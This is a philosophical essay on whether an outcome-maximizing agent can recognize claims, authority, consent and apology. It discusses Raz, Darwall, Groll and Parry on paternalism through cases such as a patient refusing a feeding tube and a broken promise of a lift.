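Enoch interprets Joseph Raz's theory of authority as an account of when people have a standing reason to do as someone says. Raz's normal justification thesis ties authority to helping people act on reasons they already have. Raz adds an independence condition, which requires that acting on the right reasons be more important in the matter at hand than deciding for yourself. A traffic authority can meet this condition, but a matchmaker who chose your spouse might not, however good her judgment.

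Raz also explains how directions from an authority should affect a person's reasoning. Star and Delmas (2011), in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, illustrate his view with a speed limit. For Raz, the limit gives a driver a preemptive reason, which replaces some of her other reasons, rather than one more consideration to weigh against her own estimate of a safe speed. On his fuller account, this preemptive reason combines a reason to keep to the limit with an exclusionary reason not to act on certain reasons for driving faster.

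An exclusionary reason does not have to outweigh the reasons it excludes. If the speed limit already reflects how dangerous the road is, a driver who weighs the limit against her own estimate of the danger counts the danger twice. An exclusionary reason can also exclude only some reasons. The speed limit might exclude her opinion that the bend is safe at a higher speed, but not the fact that her passenger is having a heart attack.

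Raz's account of authority looks promising for the optimizer. Claims, like authoritative directives, seem to exclude some considerations instead of being weighed against them, and Raz justifies the exclusion by how well people do when they accept it. Accepting another person's authority also gives that person a say in what the optimizer does, unlike adopting a rule that the optimizer can revise alone.

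### The financial expert

Besides the expert in Chinese cooking, Darwall offers a counterexample about saving for retirement, which McBride (2011) examines in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*. Suppose Darwall has good prudential reasons to save, and nobody else depends on his doing so. He would act on these reasons better if he did whatever a financial expert told him. He stipulates that he would do best to treat her as entitled to give him orders, not just as a source of good advice. Like the cook, she seems to meet Raz's condition without having any right to be obeyed.

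Raz agrees that the expert has no practical authority over Darwall, but denies that the case meets his condition for such authority. Once she has told Darwall which fund to choose, he can rely on her expertise to believe that it is the right one. He then knows as much about that choice as she does, so he gains nothing by treating her opinion as an order. She has authority only over what he should believe. A legislator who decides which side of the road people should drive on is different, because there may be no right side until she has chosen one.

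This reply works if Darwall lacks only information. But suppose he believes everything the expert tells him and still sells his shares whenever the market falls, unless he thinks of her advice as an order. He knows as much as she does about what he should do, but would do it more reliably if he treated her as an authority. She still could not complain of disobedience if he ignored her advice. Raz could exclude this case as well, since her instruction is correct only because it expresses an expert's view, but then helping someone act on his reasons would no longer be enough to meet the condition.

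Star and Delmas defend Raz by questioning the intuition behind such examples. They argue that people rarely know what is best for another adult, and that this may be why it seems wrong to let an expert give orders. If a teacher knew everything about what was best for her student, and the student had good grounds for trusting her, they think she would have genuine authority over him. They suggest that an alarm clock with a recorded voice might also have authority over its owner, if following its directions reliably helped him act on reasons he already had.

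One can use the word "authority" in this way, but then it doesn't imply that anyone has a claim. For example, a man who sleeps through his alarm may be foolish, but he hasn't wronged anyone by failing to obey it. Raz might not object, because he aimed to explain the authority that governments claim over their subjects and parents over their children, not to give a general theory of rights. *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (Darwall 2011) agrees with him that real authorities create exclusionary reasons, but argues that the benefits of following someone's directions are the wrong kind of reason for thinking that she has authority.

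In *How Requests Create Reasons*, Mossé tries to do better by starting with duties. Suppose a stranger is lost in the subway. You have a duty to help people, but you are free to decide whom and when, so you can always tell yourself you will help the next one. If the stranger asks you for directions, you need a reason for not helping *her*. Mossé argues that requests have this power because treating them as reasons helps people fulfill duties they would otherwise keep putting off, and lets people control when they depend on others. Someone who ignores the request wrongs the person who made it.

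Here a benefit helps to explain a power to create reasons, and the resulting reason seems to involve the right person. But Mossé relies on a prior duty that leaves people some discretion, and an optimizer has no such duty. It already has decisive reason to stop for the stranger if stopping would do the most good, and decisive reason to walk on if it would not. Mossé notes that a utilitarian who denies that such duties exist could accept the theory as an explanation of why requests do *not* create reasons.

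### What a triggered reason leaves out

A pedestrian who steps into the road triggers a driver's reason to stop, and the driver owes it to him to stop. A grocer who raises the price of milk triggers your reason to buy less, but you don't owe it to her to buy less. The cases differ because the driver already owed it to each person on the road not to run them over, whereas your standing reason to save money was not a duty to anyone. Triggering applies a standing reason to a new situation, but it does not turn that reason into a duty to the person who triggered it. An optimizer's standing reason is to produce the best outcome, and it doesn't owe this to any particular person. A demand can therefore determine what the optimizer does, but it cannot by itself make the optimizer owe that action to the person who demands it.

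A person with a claim can also release others from it. Suppose Tuck, an optimizer, intends to repay Nip because Nip's children need shoes. If Nip tells him to keep the money, the children still need shoes, so Tuck may still have most reason to pay. If a stranger buys the shoes first, Tuck's reason may disappear even though Nip has not released him. Nip's words and the stranger's purchase can both affect what Tuck should do, but neither has the special role that a release has when someone holds a claim.

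Enoch's request comes closer to a claim, because you may have some reason to read his draft even if your comments would not improve it. This is possible only because his account allows a standing reason to do what a colleague asks, whether or not doing so produces the best outcome. But if that reason is value-based, it lapses when complying would do no good. On Raz's account, a financial expert who starts giving bad advice likewise loses whatever authority her good advice gave her, whereas Nip keeps his claim to the money even if he is bad at managing it.

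## Consent, refusal and paternalistic override

When Nip tells Tuck to keep the money, he uses a normative power, because he changes what Tuck owes him simply by expressing his will. Consent is another such power. Healey (2018) argues in *Consent, Rights, and Reasons for Action* that consent matters morally mainly because it changes the relationship between two people. A patient who agrees to an operation cancels a duty that the surgeon owed her, so he no longer wrongs her by operating. Her consent does not show that the operation is a good idea, and he may still have excellent reasons not to perform it. If she refuses, he still owes her that duty.

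An outcome-optimizer does not think it has duties that a patient could waive by consenting. It can still care a great deal whether people consent or refuse, because their answers affect how good the outcome will be.

### Three uses for a "yes"

A homeowner's invitation could matter to an optimizer as evidence that she would enjoy a visit. It could also matter as a cause of her welfare, since people like being asked and resent it when someone walks in unannounced. Or it could matter as part of her welfare, if a person's life goes better the more she decides what happens in it, whether or not she notices the difference.

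None of these can replace consent when an act is harmless and nobody asked permission. Suppose a neighbor with a spare key lets himself in while the owner is away, sits in her kitchen for an hour and leaves it exactly as he found it. He already knew this would not harm her, so he did not need to ask her to find out. She never learns of the visit, so she is not upset. If control over her home is part of her welfare, she has lost a little of it, but his enjoyment could easily outweigh that loss. Most people would still think he wronged her.

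Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, describes a case in which the act does good. Ernest is deep in debt, and his friend Sabina is secretly paying off what he owes. He would be very upset if he knew, but he has no view about it because it has never occurred to him that anyone might do this. Sabina is therefore not acting against his will. Groll still thinks she treats Ernest paternalistically, particularly if she also tries to keep him from finding out.

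An optimizer in Sabina's place may know Ernest well enough to predict his answer, in which case asking him would provide no new evidence. He would be angry only if he found out, so his potential anger gives the optimizer a reason to keep the secret well rather than to ask. The ingredient view does better because it counts Ernest's loss of some control over his own affairs. But debt also limits what he can do with his life, and paying it off may give him more control than the secrecy takes away. Even an optimizer that valued only people's control over their own lives might therefore pay it off secretly.

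In another version, Ernest badly wants Sabina's help but hasn't got around to asking. She pays without considering whether he would want her to. He gets what he hoped for, yet Groll thinks she still shows a paternalistic attitude, because she matched his wishes only by luck. This seems right about Sabina's attitude, but it is harder to believe that she has wronged Ernest, who will be delighted. Groll allows that some people would find a paternalistic intention here but no actual paternalism.

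### Bob and Carl

Groll's main cases involve two hospital patients. Bob has had a stroke and needs a surgically placed feeding tube to survive. His doctor explains that the risks are minimal and the benefits substantial, and he understands her. He refuses because he does not think the surgery is worth the risk.

Carl needs the same tube. He is somewhat confused about where he is, does not adequately understand the risks and benefits, and has wild conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor. But he understands that the tube would mean surgery, and he insists that he does not want it. Carl has never been competent to make such decisions, so he has left no earlier instructions, and a surrogate has to decide for him.

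Bob's refusal settles his case, unless he changes his mind. Carl's surrogate has to work out what would be good for Carl, and Carl's wishes matter because they affect what is good for him. Forcing treatment on someone who resists it can do him more harm than the illness, especially if the treatment needs his continuing cooperation, as dialysis does. Groll also thinks that a person can lack the competence to make medical decisions and still have enough of an idea of how his life should go that living by it is good for him. So the surrogate may reasonably conclude that Carl is better off without the tube, entirely because he does not want it.

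In that event neither man gets the tube, in each case because he said no. Groll calls Carl's will substantially decisive, because the surrogate weighed it with everything else and it outweighed the rest. Bob's will is structurally decisive. It removes the question of what is good for Bob from his doctor's deliberation, so she cannot discount his refusal because the tube would do him good.

Suppose that Bob's doctor does not insert the tube but reasons as Carl's surrogate did. She treats Bob's wish as one component of his good, weighs it with the others, and tells him she has decided against surgery because he does not want it. Groll imagines Bob replying, "It was not your decision to make!" The doctor has done what Bob wants because he wants it, but she has still failed to respect his will.

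Bob is objecting to how the doctor reasoned, not just to her tactless wording. A more tactful doctor who reasoned the same way would only have hidden the problem. Bob escaped surgery because of how her calculation came out, and if she had given slightly less weight to the harm of overriding him, he would have woken up with a tube.

Most definitions of paternalism do not cover this fault, because they require the paternalist to act against the other person's will. Groll proposes that someone acts paternalistically if she acts for another person's good without treating his will as structurally decisive. By this definition, Carl's surrogate is also paternalistic, but she does nothing wrong, because Carl's will does not have the authority that Bob's has.

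### Why an optimizer treats every Bob as a Carl

An optimizer in the doctor's place can count Bob's refusal as evidence about his welfare, a cause of it, or part of it. In each case, the refusal's weight depends on how much good comes of following it, so the refusal can be at most substantially decisive. An optimizer might give such refusals enormous weight and obey ninety-nine out of a hundred of them, but it would obey them in the same way that the surrogate obeys Carl.

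An agent that recognizes only value-based reasons would treat Bob and Carl differently. Bob understands his situation, so his refusal is better evidence of what would suit him. He would probably resent being overruled more than Carl would, and making his own decisions may be a larger part of his good. But these are all differences of degree. On Groll's view, Bob's doctor, unlike Carl's surrogate, has no decision to make about the tube.

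*Paternalism, Supported Decision-Making, and Expressive Respect* (Barclay, 2024) uses Groll's distinction to compare two ways of helping people with cognitive disabilities. A surrogate decides on the person's behalf, and laws in Britain and Australia now direct surrogates to find out what the person wants. In supported decision-making, helpers explain the options and help the person reach a decision, which then stands. A benevolent optimizer resembles the best kind of surrogate, who listens carefully and hates to go against the wishes of the person in her care, but always makes the decision herself.

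Many disability advocates would object to Groll's description of Carl. They think nearly everyone can make decisions with the right support, so Carl may be a Bob whom nobody has helped enough. Barclay disagrees in some cases, and argues that relying on a surrogate can sometimes show more respect for people with severe or profound disabilities. This dispute is about *whose* decisions should stand, and an optimizer cannot really take part in it because it does not let anyone's decision stand in the relevant sense.

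The same fault can occur without surgery or force. In Darwall's example, parents only urge their middle-aged daughter to eat her broccoli. Darwall regards this as a failure of respect, so proving that she needs more green vegetables would not put it right. The parents might notice how annoyed she is, conclude that a peaceful dinner would do her more good, and take the broccoli away. That would be an improvement, but they would still be managing her, just as the doctor who spares Bob the tube is still managing him.

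Groll is less sure than Darwall that authority explains every case. He imagines two company owners who each ban trans fats from the staff cafeteria for their employees' good. Eleanor surveys her employees, who unanimously oppose the ban without particularly good reasons, and imposes it anyway. Zella's employees petition for a ban. She agrees that it would be good for them and introduces it, though she does not think she needs their permission. Neither owner treats the employees' will as structurally decisive, but only Eleanor seems to do anything wrong. Groll suggests that this is because she acts partly on the belief that her employees will fail to exercise sound judgment, though they are capable of it.

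This suggestion would give the optimizer an excuse. It denies everyone the last word, including people whose judgment it considers excellent, so its denying Bob the last word does not depend on thinking he judges badly, and Groll's condition does not strictly apply to it. The excuse is weak, because Bob can complain that the decision was not his doctor's to make even if she admires his judgment. Groll concedes that his suggestion is less intuitive where the person clearly has a right to decide, and Bob clearly does.

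### How a refusal shuts out a person's own good

Suppose a friend asks you for a loan, and you are certain he will spend it on something harmful to him, such as drugs. Van Oosterum (2024), in *Paternalism and Exclusion*, uses this example to explain Enoch's view of paternalism. Enoch sees nothing wrong with having such a belief if it is true, but he thinks it is wrong to act on it, because your friend's autonomy gives you an exclusionary reason not to turn him down for his own good. You could still turn him down because you need the money yourself.

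Groll likewise thinks a refusal excludes only some considerations. Bob can refuse surgery, but he cannot necessarily demand it, since his doctor may have reasons for not operating that have nothing to do with his welfare. If Eleanor had banned trans fats to reduce her company's health-care costs, the ban would not have been paternalistic, even if her employees had disliked it.

In *Paternalism and Rights*, Groll (2018) later describes the excluded territory as a right. He argues that competent adults have a right to be the only ones who act solely, or overridingly, for their own good. In his example, Fatima is ruining her hearing at loud concerts. Her friend Rob knows she will take his car to the next one, with or without his permission, so he hides his keys. The keys are his, so hiding them violates no property right of hers. But if he hides them only to protect her hearing, Groll thinks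 he still violates her right to be in charge of her own good.

This makes ordinary kindness look suspicious. In *On the Normative Connection between Paternalism and Rights*, Sheintul (2022) describes Amy, who buys her coworker Sam a book for his birthday only because he will enjoy it. Groll answers that people who give presents normally have implicit permission, but Sheintul doubts that coworkers have given each other this permission. She thinks Amy would do wrong only if Sam had asked people not to give him books. The relevant right, if there is one, would be a right against others taking over decisions that are properly one's own.

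Sheintul's version also fits the optimizer better. An optimizer acts for everyone's good at once, so it might override Bob largely to spare his family grief. Groll's right would not protect him then, because the optimizer would not be acting solely or overridingly for his good. Bob would still object that someone had taken over his decision.

Jonathan Parry goes further than Enoch or Groll, and gives people something like ownership of their own good. Parry (2017), in *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention*, calls this the Power of Prudential Exclusion. Just as a person can prevent others from permissibly using her property by withholding her consent, she can competently refuse a benefit, and others may then no longer justify what they do to her by pointing to that benefit. Parry supports this with a pair of hospital cases:

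- A patient will die unless he breathes a medicinal gas. It contains a substance that his religion forbids, so he competently refuses it. The doctor pumps it into his room anyway.
- A patient with a slipped disc refuses the same gas for the same reason. The man in the next bed wants it, and will develop a lifelong debilitating condition without it. There is no time to move either of them, so the doctor has to fill the whole ward.

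Parry thinks the doctor clearly acts wrongly in the first case but may well act permissibly in the second. This is surprising because she infringes the same rights in both cases and does less good in the second. Parry's explanation is that the first patient has made his own good unavailable as a justification, whereas the man in the next bed has not done the same with his.

An optimizer would have trouble reaching both verdicts. Suppose that saving the first patient's life is worth 100 units and preventing the debilitating condition is worth 40. To rule out pumping the gas in the first case, the optimizer has to count making someone breathe it against his will as a loss of more than 100. But then it must also rule out pumping the gas in the second case, where the benefit is only 40. It can reach both verdicts if it sets the loss at, say, 30 and gives no value to any benefit that a person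 has refused. Pumping the gas then totals −30 in the first case and +10 in the second.

But if the first patient's survival is worth nothing, the optimizer has no reason to look for a medicine without the forbidden substance, or to be pleased if he recovers unaided. Parry's view does not have this implication. The philosopher Seth Lazar had objected that nobody can stop his own life from being valuable by saying so. Parry replies that a refusal creates a new consideration that defeats the reasons for intervening, and need not make the life less valuable. Similarly, the owner of a great painting may decide what happens to it even though its value gives everyone a reason to care. A designer could make the optimizer's ranking count the patient's survival unless it comes about by a means he refused. That would work here, but the designer would be copying the patient's claim into the ranking,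 as with Mary's permission to use her driveway.

Parry has since widened the theory slightly. In the talk *Why Paternalism is Wrong (When it is Wrong)* (2024), Parry said that people who try to benefit us against our will trespass on a domain that is ours to control. According to the London School of Economics' summary (2026), the published paper of the same title applies this to people who try to benefit us "without adequately consulting our will". The new wording covers Sabina, who never acted against Ernest's will but did not consult it either.

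### A competent refusal that should perhaps not stand

Van Oosterum thinks all these exclusionary accounts are too strong. He adapts a case from Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* in which a young man, Tom, wants to kill himself to express his disappointment at, say, missing out on a job he badly wanted or a rabbit he had hoped to adopt from a shelter. Tom is competent and not mentally ill, and he knows he would probably change his mind. His friends have begged him to think of his own well-being, and he has refused. Van Oosterum thinks it would be right to stop him for his own sake.

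On Parry's account, Tom's refusal seems to rule out his own good as a justification for stopping him. Parry might answer that people can wrong someone without acting wrongly. A woman who breaks a promise to meet a friend so that she can help an accident victim wrongs her friend but acts rightly overall. Van Oosterum replies that the victim's injuries justify what the woman does, whereas the only comparable justification for stopping Tom is his well-being, which he has excluded. If people stop him for some other reason, their act may be justified, but it is no longer paternalistic.

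Enoch and Groll say only that others should not act for the sake of a person's well-being when she refuses, not that her refusal deprives her well-being of its power to justify. Van Oosterum argues that they face a dilemma. If the exclusionary reason a refusal gives always takes priority over the reasons it excludes, nobody may stop Tom for his own good. If a large enough benefit can outweigh it, it is just an ordinary reason that usually outweighs others, and calling it exclusionary adds nothing.

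The natural way out is to limit what the refusal excludes. Raz gives the example of Colin, who promises his wife that he will decide about their son's education only on the basis of the boy's interests. The promise excludes Colin's own convenience, but not considerations of justice to other people. Perhaps autonomy similarly excludes some of the good an intervention would do but not all of it. Van Oosterum tries to draw the line using three theories of well-being:

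- If well-being consists of a list of goods, such as knowledge and friendship, someone has to say which goods a refusal excludes, and there is no obvious way to choose.
- If it consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, a refusal might exclude these only up to a certain amount. But any particular threshold looks arbitrary, and an outsider would be setting it.
- If it consists of getting what one wants, a refusal might have exclusionary force only when it expresses an informed desire. But Tom is informed.

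Van Oosterum instead weighs ordinary reasons on both sides, taking into account facts that strengthen or weaken them. For example, being the only person nearby strengthens your reason to help a stranger, although it is not itself a reason to help. In Tom's case, the amount of good life he would lose strengthens the reason to stop him. The reason to leave him alone is weaker than usual because the choice is not very significant by his own standards. On this view, paternalism is usually wrong because the reasons against interfering are usually stronger.

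Cholbi (2016), in *Paternalism and our Rational Powers*, also thinks that an act's being paternalistic is a powerful but not decisive objection to it. He adds that we should weigh how far the act intrudes on a person's judgment as well as the size of the benefit. A friend who encourages you to be thrifty by insisting that you not buy her a birthday present intrudes less than one who disables the pop-up advertisements on your computer.

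Tom's case is a difficulty for exclusionary accounts, but van Oosterum's criticism of the limits seems too demanding. Almost any right that can give way has a threshold that nobody can state precisely, and he does not say how much good it takes to outweigh a refusal either. Parry's account also leaves room for the view that a refusal is invalid if the person's reasons are "just plain silly", which would resolve Tom's case. But the test for silly refusals has to consider more than how bad they are for the person refusing. Otherwise every refusal that harmed the refuser would be invalid, and Bob would lose his authority whenever he needed it.

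Bob's case raises a separate difficulty for weighing. He will die without the tube, so he may have as much to lose as Tom. Van Oosterum can say that Bob's refusal matters more to him, and nothing suggests that Bob expects to change his mind. But van Oosterum also suggests that some exercises of autonomy are more valuable than others, and gives a Jehovah's Witness's religious objection to a blood transfusion as an example of a valuable one. Bob has only an exaggerated fear of a small risk, or an unusual view of how much risk is worth taking. If the weight of his refusal depends on how valuable this exercise of autonomy is for him, his doctor may have a good case for operating.

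A defender of claims can accept that a refusal is weighed against other reasons, and sometimes outweighed, without accepting that its weight comes from the good of following it. Groll's two categories leave out refusals of this kind. Mary's claim to her driveway has the same kind of weight, even though it is outweighed when an ambulance has to block the driveway.

Suppose Bob's doctor learns that he is so easygoing that, if she operated against his will, he would be over his anger by the next day and glad of the tube for years. If she now gives his refusal less weight, she was counting it as part of his good, but if she gives it just as much, she recognizes his authority, even if she thinks some emergency could outweigh it. Van Oosterum may therefore be right that respecting a refusal does not require exclusion, but this does not help the optimizer, which would give Bob's refusal less weight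 as soon as it learned how forgiving he was.

### What value-based reasons can say for Bob

The optimizer still has several reasons to oppose paternalism. Darwall finds two value-based defenses of autonomy in John Stuart Mill's writings. One, from *On Liberty*, is that individuals may be the best judges of what will bring them pleasure, so others who interfere for their benefit will often get it wrong. Using one's own judgment can also be enjoyable in itself. The other, which Darwall thinks Mill probably also held, is that running one's own life is part of happiness itself, so even a successful interference deprives the person of something.

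Mill's defense, that people know best what is good for them, is strong when they are choosing friends, careers or what to do on a Sunday, but weaker where they repeatedly make the same mistakes. Conly's *Against Autonomy* starts from the observation that Americans are too fat, have too much debt and save too little. She thinks advice and willpower have not worked well, and recommends that governments ban things like cigarettes and trans fats. Mill's defense gives an optimizer no principled objection to such bans. An optimizer should support them if Conly is right about the facts and oppose them if she is wrong, and in either case what people have agreed to matters only through its effects.

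The defense that autonomy is part of welfare does not depend on people's being good judges, and it gives the optimizer a reason to obey Bob even when he is mistaken. But it is awkward when the refusal concerns the person's own survival, because the more the optimizer values Bob's running his own life, the more reason it has to keep him alive to do so. Suppose the tube would give Bob ten more years, and he would make thousands of decisions for himself in that time. An optimizer that values self-direction has to weigh one overridden decision against all of those. It can give the decision about the tube extra weight because so much depends on it, but Bob may well face other momentous decisions in those ten years.

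Bob sees no such conflict. He expects his doctor to abide by the decision he is making now, and he isn't asking her to maximize the number of decisions he makes over his lifetime.

A more promising value-based defense applies to the whole practice of letting patients decide. Groll says that the force of Bob's refusal does not depend on how much good comes of following it. But in a footnote he leaves open whether patients have the authority to refuse because of the good it promotes or protects. He notes that Mill, John Rawls and Joseph Raz developed versions of this idea, that Feinberg and Darwall rejected it, and that his argument does not depend on who is right. Someone can therefore accept everything Groll says about Bob and still think that value explains why patients have this authority.

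Some of Parry's reasons for his Power of Prudential Exclusion would suit such a view. He argues that people have an interest in shaping their lives according to their own values and in not being under other people's control, and that the power makes certain relationships possible. If anyone could justify interfering with you by pointing to your good, you could not give your family or close friends special permission to look after you. But Parry also appeals to people's moral status, which he does not treat as one more interest to promote. Van Oosterum objects that showing how valuable a power would be does not show that people have it. Bentham made much the same objection to natural rights, and those who believe that value explains authority still need to answer it.

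Suppose Bob, a competent patient, refuses a tube at a hospital whose board consists entirely of optimizers, who recognize only value-based reasons. The board might find that patients do best when doctors treat every competent refusal as final, without asking whether the particular patient would be better off with treatment. It would then have an excellent reason to give Bob the last word. But that reason would be of limited use to a doctor who was also an optimizer. She would follow the rule only when she expected the best results from following it, and would look out for patients with whom she could safely break it. The board would do better to hire doctors who thought that the decision was Bob's.

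## Apology and being held to account

Suppose Bob wakes up to find that his doctor has given him the feeding tube he refused. He will probably resent what she did, even if the tube is keeping him alive, and he will expect her to answer for it. An outcome-optimizer in her place could truthfully tell him how much good the tube was doing, but that would only repeat the reasoning he objects to.

### Resentment and the objective attitude

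In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), P. F. Strawson used the term "reactive attitudes" for responses such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness, which people have to the goodwill, ill will or indifference that others show them. If someone treads on your hand, it may hurt just as much whether he was trying to help you or acting out of contempt for you, but the contempt will make you feel a kind of resentment that you would not feel otherwise. Indignation is the corresponding attitude on behalf of other people, and guilt is the attitude a person takes to his own conduct. Strawson thought all of these rest on a demand that people show each other a reasonable degree of goodwill or regard.

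Resentment can be misplaced in two ways. The man standing on your hand may explain that someone pushed him, or that he did not see your hand. You then stop resenting the injury, but you still expect regard from him, since he never failed to show it. Or you may learn that he is a small child or is living in a delusion, and stop demanding that regard, at least for now. You then take what Strawson called the objective attitude, seeing him as someone to manage, treat or train. You may still fear him, pity him or even love him in some ways, but you can only pretend to quarrel or reason with him.

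People can take the objective attitude toward ordinary adults too, perhaps to work out a policy or to escape the strains of a relationship. Strawson thought nobody could keep this up for long, but an outcome-optimizer never takes any other attitude. It may be fond of Bob and talk with him for hours, but it treats his anger as a condition to understand and relieve. If Bob hit it, it might try to stop him from doing it again, but it would not resent the blow as a breach of a duty he owed it.

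A benevolent optimizer also shows that people demand more than goodwill. Bob's doctor had plenty of goodwill, as do the inhabitants of Nowheresville, but he didn't respect Bob's say in the matter. Darwall's interpretation of the reactive attitudes, described in *"Freedom and Resentment" and Consequentialism* (Miller 2014), makes this explicit. On that interpretation, to resent what someone did is to believe that you had the authority to demand they act differently.

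### Blaming someone because it would do good

Strawson's lecture was about free will. He was partly answering philosophers he called optimists, who thought people could be responsible even if earlier causes determined everything they did. The optimists justified praise, blame and punishment as useful for regulating conduct, and that usefulness does not depend on whether determinism is true.

J. J. C. Smart defended such a view in *Free-Will, Praise and Blame* (1961). In his example, a schoolboy, Tommy, has not done his homework. If Tommy is too slow to do it, there is no point in threatening him, but if he is lazy, a threat may get him to work. Holding Tommy responsible therefore means treating him as someone blame could influence. Smart thought that clear-headed people would go on grading each other's conduct but would stop passing judgment in any deeper sense.

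Strawson imagines an opponent of the optimists objecting that usefulness is "not even the right sort of basis" for blame as people understand it. Darwall takes up this objection and argues that the good effects of blaming someone are the wrong kind of reason to think them blameworthy. Suppose Tommy's teacher realizes that blaming him for a broken window would frighten the whole class into behaving. This gives her a reason to *say* that he broke it, but it is not evidence that he did. She also could not come to resent him by thinking about how useful resenting him would be.

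Darwall makes a similar objection to theories that say punishment is justified because it fits the crime. Even if the world is better when wrongdoers suffer, it does not follow that anyone has the authority to make them suffer. An optimizer that shared Moore's view of desert might punish wrongdoers, including itself, to make the whole better, but that reason would not give it the authority to do so.

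Miller thinks Darwall has misread Strawson, who attributes the remark about the right sort of basis to an opponent. At the end of the lecture, Strawson calls the optimists' position the right one, provided they radically modify it to take account of the reactive attitudes. He also thinks that if people could choose whether to keep these attitudes, they could choose rationally only by weighing the gains and losses to human life. On Miller's reading, usefulness seems the wrong kind of reason to people involved with each other, but it may seem the right kind to someone looking at the practice from outside.

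Miller acknowledges that this leaves Darwall's own argument intact. It also helps the optimizer less than it might seem to, because someone who has stepped back may see good reasons to scold or punish people but, on Miller's account, will draw no conclusions about who *deserves* it. Human beings take this view only temporarily, but it is the only view an optimizer would have.

More recent forward-looking theories distinguish the practice of blaming from the judgments people make within it. John Rawls's *Two Concepts of Rules* (1955) explains this distinction with an example from baseball. A batter cannot ask for a fourth strike by arguing that it would be best on the whole, but someone designing the game can ask whether three is the best number. In *Building Better Beings* (2013), Manuel Vargas argues that praise and blame are worth having because they make people better at recognizing moral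 considerations and acting on them. But people taking part in the practice ask what someone did and what attitude he showed, not whether blaming him would improve him.

Richard Arneson defends a version of Smart's theory that leaves room for such rules. Victoria McGeer (2014) interprets Strawson himself as a consequentialist and has developed a related theory on which other people's responses help maintain a person's moral capacities.

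As in his dispute with Raz, Darwall denies that usefulness can give anyone authority, even if it justifies a whole practice of blaming. The baseball comparison suggests an answer. An umpire has real authority to call a batter out, but only because people play a game they enjoy. Perhaps victims similarly get their standing to complain from a practice that people are better off having.

Even if this is right, it does not make an optimizer a participant in the practice. It could learn the rules and correctly say who was to blame for the broken window. But it would decide whether to blame that person based on the effects of doing so, like an umpire who makes accurate calls except when an inaccurate one would please more people. Levy, in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, notes that good consequences might justify expressing an attitude even when having it would be unjustified. An optimizer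 would express resentment only for this kind of reason.

### What an apology does

Someone who apologizes admits that he did wrong, acknowledges that his victim is entitled to complain, and lets her decide how to respond. Strawson similarly describes someone who asks for forgiveness as acknowledging that his victim could properly resent the attitude he showed, and as repudiating that attitude. If she forgives him, she accepts the repudiation and gives up her resentment.

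In *Articulating an Uncompromising Forgiveness* (2001), Pamela Hieronymi explains why repudiating a wrong matters. If someone wrongs you and never takes it back, the suggestion that people may treat you that way remains, and your resentment is a protest against it. A sincere apology withdraws the suggestion, so you can forgive him without conceding that what he did was acceptable or that it does not matter what people do to you. In *The Apologetic Stance* (2015), Jeffrey Helmreich puts more weight on how the offender treats the victim than on how the offender feels, which helps explain why private remorse is not enough, however painful.

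For Darwall, an apology is a natural expression of guilt, by which a person makes himself answerable to someone else. A guilty person responds to the victim's complaint, but he also sees himself as to blame from a point of view that he shares with everyone, including people he has never harmed.

Darwall connects this with John Locke's account of the rights people would have without a government. According to Locke, anyone may punish an offender, but only the victim, or someone acting for her, may exact compensation. Suppose the parents who urged their middle-aged daughter to eat her broccoli come to see that this was disrespectful. Anyone could criticize them for it, but Darwall argues that by apologizing to her, they recognize a further authority she has as the person they disrespected.

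Locke added that a magistrate may remit an offender's punishment when the public good requires it, but may not cancel the compensation due to the victim. An optimizer could follow the rule about punishment, since it cares about the public good. But it would also cancel the compensation if that did enough good, because it does not regard the compensation as the victim's to waive or insist on.

Lerm (2015), in *Moral reasons of our own*, doubts Darwall's explanation of accountability, since people also answer to their own consciences and to bystanders. Lerm argues that moral reasons that do not depend on anyone's demands would explain these practices better. If so, Darwall may be wrong about where obligations come from, but the optimizer would still have to recognize that an injured person can forgive the injury in a way that a bystander cannot.

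### Two broken promises

Suppose an optimizer has promised to drive Ana to a job interview. That morning it learns that Ben, a stranger, needs a lift to an interview on the other side of town. It estimates the good that each trip would do, after allowing for Ana's disappointment and any loss of trust. The table shows three ways this might go:

| What happens | Estimated good (Ana / Ben) | Actual good (Ana / Ben) | Good lost by the choice | Who can complain |
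|---|---|---|---|---|
| It correctly drives Ben | 10 / 12 | 10 / 12 | 0 | Ana |
| It mistakenly drives Ben | 10 / 12 | 10 / 7 | 3 | Ana |
| It mistakenly drives Ana | 10 / 8 | 10 / 13 | 3 | Nobody |

If the optimizer correctly drives Ben, it has done what it set out to do and has nothing to take back. It can still be sorry that Ana missed her interview. If it values people in the way Chappell recommends, it can be sorry for her in particular, not just for the 10 units. But Ana's mother may feel the same without owing Ana anything.

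An agent that recognizes only value-based reasons might even feel worse than a bystander would about letting someone down, because it was the one who did so. Bernard Williams called this sort of feeling "agent-regret". His example is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own, and who will feel differently about it than any spectator. The driver has not wronged the child, however, so an agent can have this feeling without recognizing a claim.

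A human driver might also have broken the promise if Ben had been bleeding and needed a hospital. She would not think she had made the wrong choice, but she would still think she owed Ana a call and an explanation, and perhaps help getting another interview. The optimizer would do these things only if they were worth the trouble. If Ana had already found another job and no longer cared, it would have no reason to call.

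The optimizer that mistakenly drives Ben seems to have more to apologize for. It can tell Ana sincerely that it made a mistake and that the mistake cost her an interview. But what it regrets is the loss of 3 units, and it would regret the same loss if it had mistakenly driven Ana. It would then have kept its promise to her, and Ben, whom it had promised nothing, would have missed out. So the optimizer's regret is the same whether it has let a person down or merely failed to help them.

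People are often right to apologize for carelessness, but if the optimizer was careless over Ana's lift, it owed the extra care no more to Ana than to Ben. An optimizer takes care only as long as the expected benefit of a better estimate outweighs the time and effort of making one. If it took exactly that much care and still got the answer wrong, it was unlucky, and it was careless only if it took less.

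### Apologizing for the sake of the effects

An optimizer would often have good reason to say it was sorry, because apologies calm people, can repair relationships and may prevent lawsuits. Many American states bar patients from using a doctor's expressions of sympathy against her in court, but most of these laws do not protect admissions of fault. A doctor can therefore often say "I am sorry this happened to you" without legal risk, while "I am sorry I did this to you" may expose her to damages. An optimizer could say either, but only the first would come naturally to it.

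An apology can be sincere even when the person has a useful reason to make it. A man may apologize to his wife because he is afraid she will leave him, and still mean it. His fear explains why he apologizes and why he does it now, but his sincerity depends on whether he accepts what he is saying.

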